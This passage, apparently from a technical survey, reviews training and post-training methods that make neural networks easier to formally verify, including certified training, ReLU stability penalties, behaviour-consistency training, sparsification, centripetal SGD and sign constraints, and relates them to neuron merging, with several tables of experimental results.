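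For all the certified training methods in *CTBENCH*, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose at small radii, but the relationship was unclear at large radii. IBP training therefore seems to simplify networks more than a strong verifier requires, and the extra simplification lowers accuracy.

Some certified networks are still hard for current tools to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark named Challenging Certified Training and lists a question mark instead of an answer for at least 17 of its queries. On two others, only one tool recorded a proof, after 298 and 481 seconds. The benchmark's name suggests that its designers looked for hard cases, so these results do not describe certified networks in general.

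### Why certified training benefits from width

Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of different depths and widths with IBP at 2/255. As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. The share kept rising as width increased from half to 16 times the usual size, though by less each time. On test images, networks two or four times as wide as usual had certified accuracy about 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points higher in every setting they tried except IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it was 0.2 points lower.

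Tightness fell gradually as these trained networks became wider, so width did not help by making the bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues explain the benefit of width with a simplified reconstruction problem in which images vary in only 100 independent ways. A linear layer of 100 neurons can pass on all the information in these images, but each neuron has to mix many pixels. If the directions of variation are random and there are far more than 100 pixels, reconstructing the image from this layer with IBP gives intervals about 64 times as wide as the original ones. Even the best possible intervals are about 8 times as wide. A layer with one neuron per pixel can copy each pixel and leave the intervals unchanged.

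Extra width helps merging when the added neurons duplicate existing ones. It can help certified training when the added neurons keep different inputs apart, but such neurons may be harder to merge. For example, a network with hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), inputs between 0 and 1, and output y = h₁ + h₂ has an output range of 0 to 2, which IBP computes exactly. The merge rule of Elboher and colleagues replaces the pair with 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which can reach 4, twice the original maximum.

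### From tight bounds to good merging

No published study appears to compare neuron merging in otherwise identical networks after standard, adversarial and certified training. The nearest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who remove only stable neurons and so introduce no error. The table shows six of their twelve networks, with neuron counts averaged over each network's queries. DiffAI is an early form of certified training with interval bounds.

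| Network | Robust training | Neurons before | Neurons after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×256 | none | 1,536 | 992 | 65% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 5,704 | 2,211 | 39% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | DiffAI | 48,064 | 3,251 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | none | 14,436 | 7,607 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 62,464 | 6,495 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | adversarial and certified | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3% |

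The robustly trained networks shrank far more, but they also started out much larger, and the perturbation radii are not matched. The DiffAI network still had more neurons after reduction than the smaller MNIST convolutional network without robust training. Two other CIFAR-10 networks, also listed as having no robust training, shrank to 9% and 13% of their original size. These results weaken the pattern if the labels are correct, but one network's name, WideKW, may refer to Kolter and Wong, who developed an early certified training method.

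The difference between Ladner and Althoff's two MNIST networks remains unexplained. One of them has the same 6×256 shape as the network here, and they kept at most 15% of its neurons at a radius of 0.01. If both groups used the same benchmark network, robust training cannot explain that large reduction, and the 65% of neurons left here would mainly reflect harder queries.

Removing stable neurons also reduced the solving time by a smaller factor than the network size. On the CIFAR-100 network, a 40-fold reduction in size that kept all the unstable neurons made the solver α,β-CROWN only 2.5 times as fast.

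That tight bounds make neurons easier to merge is therefore an inference. It is best supported when merging replaces neurons with constants. In Ladner and Althoff's method, the error this adds is the sum of the removed neurons' ranges, weighted by their absolute outgoing weights. IBP computes the same sum over the whole layer, so the certified training loss directly penalises this error. The loss also keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, which leaves a larger margin to absorb the error.

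In the extreme case, IBP alone proves the property. A tool could then replace every neuron in a hidden layer with its interval and the proof would still succeed, but the reduction would be useless because one pass of IBP has already proved the property. IBP alone is enough for 54% of test images on the IBP-trained network above and for fewer than 1% on the MTL-IBP network.

Abstraction could help more on images that IBP cannot settle but an exact solver can. These make up about half of all test images for SABR and nearly two thirds for MTL-IBP. Deleting always-off neurons would shrink both networks considerably. After that, further gains for an exact solver would have to come mainly from merging or freezing the few unstable neurons, but no one has measured how wide these neurons' ranges are or how similar the neurons are to one another.

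The inference is weaker for merging similar neurons, because tight bounds do not guarantee similar incoming weights or similar values on sample inputs, as the pair h₁ and h₂ shows. However, neurons that are off on every sample have identical values on those samples, so certified training should at least give the method of Ashok and colleagues more neurons to merge.

Certified training might also reduce the copying that sign rules require, since tight bounds need most of the weight along the paths from an input to an output to have the same sign. But a tightness of 0.98 still allows a few small weights of the opposite sign, and one such weight can force a copy. Researchers could check this on existing certified networks by counting how many neurons need a second copy after removing the always-off ones.

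## Training experiments that aim to make networks easier to verify

Certified training lowers a bound on the network's output and, as a side effect, produces stable neurons and narrow ranges. Other researchers target these properties directly, either through the training loss or by changing the weights of a trained network. They tested the resulting networks with ordinary verifiers, not merging tools, so any benefit for merging is an inference. That benefit would depend on which obstacle to merging a method removes: unstable neurons, neurons that differ too much from their replacements, or outgoing weights of mixed sign.

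### A penalty on unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be robust and easy to verify at the same time. Their ReLU stability penalty uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's weighted sum, which they compute with interval arithmetic. For each neuron, they add a multiple of

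−tanh(1 + l · u)

to the adversarial training loss. If the neuron is always on or always off, l and u have the same sign and the penalty is close to −1. A neuron whose sum ranges from −1 to 3 has a penalty of 0.96, and raising its lower bound to −0.1 reduces the penalty to −0.60. Since interval bounds err only on the side of instability, the penalty never overlooks an unstable neuron.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each unstable ReLU neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case search. In practice, the reduction is smaller. On a convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, training with a strong penalty left 16% as many unstable neurons as training without it. Exact verification became 65 times as fast, and test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times as fast at radii from 0.1 to 0.3.

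The penalty reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, the share of images that the verifier proved robust within two minutes rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Accuracy under a PGD attack also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%, so the network had become easier to verify without becoming more robust.

Much of the total speedup came from simpler steps that Xiao and colleagues took first. With adversarial training alone, the verifier proved 19% of 100 MNIST images robust, with an hour allowed for each. They then penalised the sum of absolute weights (ℓ1 regularisation) and set weights below 0.001 to zero. With these changes, the verifier proved 89% of the 10,000 test images robust within two minutes each, and test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

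A tool can combine stable neurons without error, but only if it identifies them as stable. For example, ReLU(x₁ + 1) and ReLU(x₂ + 1) are always on when the inputs are between 0 and 1. If the output is their sum, one linear neuron, x₁ + x₂ + 2, can replace both, and the maximum stays at 4. The max/min merge rule would instead produce 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which can reach 6. Stability training would therefore help the reduction of Zhong and colleagues directly, but it would help a tool that merges by weights alone only if the tool first handled the stable neurons separately.

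### Eighteen ways to stabilise neurons

Dong Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, compared the ReLU stability penalty with two methods of their own. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum ranges from −2.2 to 0.2. "Bias shaping" lowers the neuron's bias by 0.2, so the neuron is always off. If the lower bound were closer to zero, the method would raise the bias instead. "Stable pruning" sets the neuron's weights and bias to zero. Training continues after each change, so the remaining weights can compensate.

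The study combined each of the three methods with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, from sampling training images to computing precise bounds, giving 18 combinations. It trained a 2×256 and a 6×256 network for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, each with five random seeds, and ran three leading verifiers on 50 robustness queries per network.

Dong Xu and colleagues found that verifiers could settle about 90% of the queries from a 2022 competition within 30 seconds, mostly with coarse bounds or a quick attack. To make their test harder, they chose radii near the point where proofs and counterexamples were about equally common, which forces a verifier to split unstable neurons.

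The stability penalty raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points on the 2×256 network and by 55 points on the 6×256 network, without loss of accuracy. Stable pruning raised the share by only about one point on the CIFAR-10 network, because most of its neurons were already stable. The best combinations let a verifier solve up to 5.9 times as many queries, or solve them up to 14 times as fast. Accepting a loss of about one point of accuracy raised the largest speedup to more than 30 times.

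No combination was best everywhere, and more precise bounds did not clearly justify the extra training time. On the 2×256 network, the stability penalty with the most precise estimator took more than five times as long to train as the baseline, while interval bounds, which need less computation, gave the 26-point gain. "Solved" also includes cases where the verifier finds a counterexample, so these figures measure how quickly a verifier reaches an answer, not how robust the networks are.

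### Neuron behaviour consistency

Zongxin Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing bounds during training. They compare the network's behaviour on each training image with its behaviour on an altered version within the perturbation radius. The loss is

classification loss − β · (Σ cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)/γᵢ − KL).

Here vᵢ and vᵢ′ are the weighted sums in hidden layer i for the original and the altered image, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine similarity, cos(v, v′) = v · v′/(|v||v′|), is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of output probabilities differ. The divisor γᵢ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, which leaves large layers freer to change. An attack similar to PGD searches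 for the altered image that minimizes the expression in brackets.

A cosine of exactly 1 means that no neuron has switched on or off, but a value slightly below 1 does not guarantee this. If two neurons change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second has switched off, yet the cosine is still 0.9998. The similarity also ignores scale, so doubling every sum in a layer does not change it. The method can therefore make neurons stable without narrowing their ranges, which would help a tool that deletes stable neurons more than one that freezes nearly constant ones.

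The experiments covered six convolutional architectures. Three, with about 0.16, 0.17 and 1.9 million parameters, classified MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. The other three, with 0.17, 0.34 and 2.4 million, classified CIFAR-10 images. α,β-CROWN verified the networks, with a limit of two minutes per MNIST query. The table shows the share of stable neurons on MNIST, with the share of images proved robust in brackets. All networks were trained at a radius of 0.3. TRADES is an adversarial training method that balances accuracy against consistent predictions.

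| Parameters and test radius | PGD | TRADES | ReLU stability penalty | Behaviour consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million, 0.1 | 84.7% (95.0%) | 72.0% (96.6%) | 68.0% (96.4%) | 84.7% (97.2%) |
| 0.16 million, 0.2 | 65.7% (86.7%) | 34.8% (89.5%) | 25.2% (79.0%) | 64.5% (92.2%) |
| 0.16 million, 0.3 | 40.7% (35.5%) | 6.2% (29.4%) | 2.4% (7.0%) | 47.8% (60.1%) |
| 0.17 million, 0.1 | 81.5% (93.0%) | 69.4% (96.8%) | 65.9% (96.9%) | 86.6% (97.0%) |
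| 0.17 million, 0.2 | 66.1% (71.3%) | 27.7% (85.6%) | 20.5% (71.8%) | 68.0% (91.8%) |
| 0.17 million, 0.3 | 37.2% (8.2%) | 2.9% (13.3%) | 1.4% (3.9%) | 53.9% (47.4%) |
| 1.9 million, 0.1 | 69.3% (87.8%) | 78.4% (94.5%) | 48.4% (86.0%) | 92.1% (96.6%) |
| 1.9 million, 0.2 | 10.0% (0.2%) | 17.2% (2.3%) | 4.3% (1.5%) | 68.7% (46.3%) |
| 1.9 million, 0.3 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 52.5% (0.0%) |

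The advantage of consistency training grows with the radius. At 0.1 all four methods work fairly well, but at 0.3 only consistency training keeps about half the neurons stable on every network. Its networks lost little accuracy on MNIST, scoring 98.8% to 99.0%, compared with 98.2% to 99.3% for the others.

Zongxin Liu and colleagues report speedups of up to 450%. On the 0.17-million-parameter network at a radius of 0.2, the average verification time was 8.7 seconds, compared with 39.1 seconds for the stability penalty. There was no speedup on the largest network at a radius of 0.3. Half its neurons were stable, but the verifier still proved nothing within two minutes and averaged about 108 seconds per query with every training method.

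In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each method was tuned to reach similar accuracy, and the radius was 2/255. Consistency training again gave the highest share of proofs, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in the largest network were stable.

Oddly, the ReLU stability penalty produced fewer stable neurons than plain PGD training in every row except the last, where both produced none. Zongxin Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty depends on bounds that shift with the radius, but this does not explain why it failed at the radius used in training. A likelier reason is the shape of the penalty. For a neuron with bounds of −5 and 5, the penalty is −tanh(−24), where the curve is practically flat, so training gets almost no signal about which way to move the bounds. Interval bounds at a radius of 0.3 are often that wide. Xiao and colleagues succeeded at this radius, but they had also shrunk the weights,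 and Dong Xu and colleagues used radii of at most 0.02.

### Penalties that cover the whole input domain

A 2026 successor replaces the curved penalty with simpler ones. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies small networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. An exact solver then searches for the input with the lowest output, using one binary variable for each unstable neuron. Tsay tests three penalties:

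- The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons.
- The stable-neuron penalty is the average distance to stability, which for an unstable neuron is the smaller of −l and u.
- The relaxation penalty is the gap between the network's true output and the output that a linear program allows when the binary variables may take fractional values.

A neuron that ranges from −5 to 5 has a distance to stability of 5, and moving either bound towards zero lowers the penalty at a constant rate. In networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, almost all 125 neurons were unstable after ordinary training, and the solver reached its 30-minute time limit. A moderate bound-width penalty left 51 to 67 unstable neurons, depending on the function, and the solver finished in 0.2 to 2.5 seconds on average, but the mean squared error rose by 75% on average. A penalty one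 tenth as strong lowered the error by 22%, though solving took longer.

In networks trained with Xiao and colleagues' penalty, at least 111 of the 125 neurons stayed unstable, and the solver still timed out on nearly all of these networks. Tsay attributes this to a weaker training signal, and the flat curve is consistent with that explanation.

Results with the relaxation penalty show that the number of unstable neurons only partly measures how hard a network is to verify. On the simplest function, the penalty left all 125 neurons unstable but cut the solving time from over 30 minutes to between 7 seconds and 10 minutes, depending on the penalty's strength. Combining it with the bound-width penalty usually worked best, but training then took 4 to 10 times as long as without a penalty, because each step solves a linear program.

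The bound-width penalty is the most relevant of the three to merging, because narrower ranges directly reduce the error from freezing neurons or putting them into buckets.

Tsay also computes the bounds over the entire input domain, so one reduced network could serve every query in it. The image experiments use a small region around each picture, and stability in such a region is less reusable. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any neuron unstable for one query is also unstable in a larger region that covers that query. Five images with 20 unstable neurons each could therefore leave 100 unstable neurons in a region that covers all five.

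The method might suit controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs and very few neurons that are stable over the whole input space. Tsay's test functions have two or five inputs, and another application has at least 50. None of these is a robustness query. Interval bounds over all possible images would probably be too wide to train with.

### Sparsifying a trained network

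Changing the weights after training avoids a new training run. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) set the smallest weights of a robust network to zero. This improved the provable bound on its error, but removing 90% of the first layer's weights gave a worse bound than removing 80%, probably because the network itself had become less robust. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) compared removing single weights with removing whole neurons. On one MNIST network, the solver Marabou solved no queries before pruning, 8 after weight pruning and 18 after neuron pruning.

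Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, choose the new weights with a linear program. They go through the network one layer at a time and minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases, subject to three conditions on a set of validation images:

- Every neuron that was on for an image stays on, and every neuron that was off stays off.
- No neuron's value in the layer changes by more than a tolerance ε.
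- The predicted class stays the same, if desired by a fixed margin.

Fixing the on and off states makes the network linear for each image, so a linear program is enough. The MNIST experiment used 200 validation images. With ε at zero, each image puts one constraint on a neuron's incoming weights, and a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more non-zero values than constraints. A first-layer neuron therefore needs at most 200 of its 784 weights. A neuron that is off for all 200 images loses all its weights and is removed.

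The table shows the share of 200 test images that DeepPoly proved robust before and after sparsification, with ε at zero.

| Network | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×50 | 90.5% → 92.5% | 68.5% → 85.5% | 22.5% → 75.5% |
| 2×100 | 85% → 92.5% | 33.5% → 85% | 3.5% → 70% |
| 5×100 | 75.5% → 92% | 13.5% → 74.5% | 0.5% → 38% |
| 8×100 | 67% → 85% | 17.5% → 60.5% | 0.5% → 28% |
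| 5×200 | 27% → 84% | 0.5% → 29.5% | 0% → 4.5% |
| 8×200 | 22.5% → 80% | 0.5% → 22% | 0% → 3% |

The largest gain was 76-fold, from 0.5% to 38%. Accuracy stayed in the same range on MNIST but fell from 85.7% to 82.5% on the task of detecting epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. Larger tolerances can reduce accuracy further, and raising ε to 0.3 lowered a large MNIST network's accuracy from above 90% to about 80%. The linear programs took between 40 seconds and about 10 minutes per MNIST network.

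Deleting the smallest weights was much less effective. On a 7×200 MNIST network, removing between 10% and 90% of the weights this way preserved accuracy but did not make the network easier to verify.

Part of the improvement comes from greater robustness. Baninajjar and colleagues ran Marabou on the 2×50 network with 1,800 queries, one for each image and wrong class. Timeouts fell from 954 with the original network to 288 with the sparse one. But the sparse network was provably robust in 269 cases where the original had a counterexample, and the reverse never occurred.

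Sparsification should help merging, because smaller weights narrow the neurons' ranges and zero weights leave fewer neurons with both positive and negative outgoing weights. But it could hurt a tool that compares incoming weights. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every validation image, the program can keep the first pixel's weight for one neuron and the second pixel's for another, even if the two neurons started out nearly identical.

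*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects more generally that methods which increase stability by changing the network do not verify the original one. The objection matters if the original network is already in use, but not if the developer deploys the changed one.

### Training neurons to become identical

Stability and sparsity make neurons easier to delete or freeze, but they do not make different neurons alike. A method from network compression makes them alike directly. *Centripetal SGD for Pruning Very Deep Convolutional Networks with Complicated Structure* (2019) divides the filters of each convolutional layer into groups before training, with one group for each filter that should remain after pruning. A filter, or kernel, corresponds to a neuron in a fully connected layer.

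At each step, all filters in a group receive the group's average gradient, and a further term pulls each filter towards the group's average weights. With learning rate τ, weight decay η and pull strength ε, the difference between two filters in a group is multiplied by

1 − τ(η + ε)

at every step, because the shared gradient cancels. If this factor is 0.999, the difference falls to 0.005% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. Even a very small ε therefore makes the filters practically identical in the end. With a very large one, such as 10, they merge at once, which amounts to training a damaged network from scratch. *Manipulating Identical Filter Redundancy for Efficient Pruning on Deep and Complicated CNN* (2021) develops the same method further. The groups can come from k-means clustering of the weights or from an even division that ignores the weights.

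This removes the obstacle of dissimilar neurons for every query. Mixed signs within a group also stop being an obstacle, because exact duplicates can merge regardless of their effects on the output.

If the neurons in each group become identical, however, abstraction refinement is unnecessary, because the developer can merge each group without error and verify the smaller network directly. Grouping would help abstraction refinement more if training stopped earlier, while the neurons in a group were similar but their differences still contributed to accuracy. The merged network would then be a good first approximation, and refinement could restore the differences needed for a proof. The goal in both papers is a smaller classifier, and no published experiment appears to combine this kind of training with a verifier.

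### Constraining the signs of the weights

When weights have mixed signs, a tool has to copy most neurons before it can merge any. A developer could prevent this by labelling the neurons inc or dec before training and resetting any weight with the wrong sign to zero after each update. A network with this sign pattern needs at most twice the width it otherwise would, so the open question is how well it trains.

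Monotone networks are more restricted, since their output must never fall when an input rises. Using only non-negative weights would limit them to convex functions, but allowing dec neurons, which lower the output when their value rises, removes this limit. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(x, 1), which is not convex. The input passes through two negative weights whose product is positive, so the function never falls as x rises.

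Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(kx)) rises from 0 to 1, more steeply as k grows. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, by Mikulincer and Reichman, proves that four layers of step neurons with non-negative weights can approximate any increasing function on a bounded region. Steep pairs of ReLUs can replace the step neurons, so a monotone network with both labels can do the same. However, the paper also proves that some increasing functions need vastly more neurons with the sign restriction than without it. Steep steps also need large weights, which amplify merging errors.

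Monotonicity in the inputs also suits only some tasks. A loan model's score might reasonably rise with income, but a digit classifier's score for 3 should fall if extra bright pixels turn the 3 into an 8. For image classifiers, only the weaker inc and dec pattern, which allows weights of either sign in the first layer, is realistic.

Researchers have tested sign constraints with exact solvers and bound calculations, but apparently not with merging. Tsay mentions surrogate networks that are convex in their inputs, which let an optimiser find the lowest output with a linear program. Verification usually requires finding the highest output, which convexity does not make easy. The signs in Fingerhut and colleagues' mixed-monotone networks are already consistent, so merging might be useful for queries that those networks' fast bounds do not settle.

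### Whether a smaller network would do as well

A developer who wants a small network to verify could train one from the start, and the evidence mostly supports this when the training method is the same. After sparsification, DeepPoly proved 85.5% of images robust at a radius of 0.02 on the 2×50 network, but only 22% on the 8×200 network. Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger MNIST network with their penalty. At a radius of 0.3, it withstood attacks slightly more often than the small one (93.3% against 92.1%), but the verifier proved only 59.6% of images robust, compared with 80.7% for the small one. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved slightly more images robust for the larger network (95.6% against 94.3%).

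The result can reverse when only the larger network has had special training. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. In line with this, DeepPoly proved 74.5% of images robust at a radius of 0.02 on the sparsified 5×100 network, compared with 68.5% on the original 2×50 network, which has a fifth as many neurons. Similarly, Dong Xu and colleagues describe small networks with little regularisation as hard enough to force verifiers into exponential search.

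Tsay's results on a five-input function show the largest difference. The solver took 1,541 seconds on average for an ordinary network of 125 neurons, but 0.52 seconds for a network of 250 neurons trained with the combined penalty. A 125-neuron network trained with the same penalty was faster still, at 0.14 seconds, but doubling the width raised the number of unstable neurons only from 66 to 88.

A larger network is therefore worth training only if it is more accurate or trains more reliably. MNIST is a poor test of this because small networks already reach about 99% accuracy. The difference between small and large networks appears when training must also make the network easy to verify. Zongxin Liu and colleagues combined the ReLU stability penalty with consistency training on networks of both sizes.

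| Parameters | Test accuracy | Proved at 0.1 | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million | 95.4% | 92.1% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.9 million | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

Up to a radius of 0.2, the larger network is at least as easy to verify as the smaller one and 3.4 points more accurate. At 0.3, the smaller network is far easier to verify. Extra neurons seem to let the network meet the additional requirements of the loss without losing accuracy, until the region is so large that too many of them are unstable.

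Small networks may also be harder to train, even when they could represent a good solution. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which inspired the stable pruning of Dong Xu and colleagues, holds that a large network contains a small one that can match its accuracy when trained alone. Finding that small network usually means training the large one first. The 2019 work on centripetal SGD supports the same conclusion for merged networks, since a wide network whose filters collapsed into groups during training was more accurate than one that had the final width from the start.
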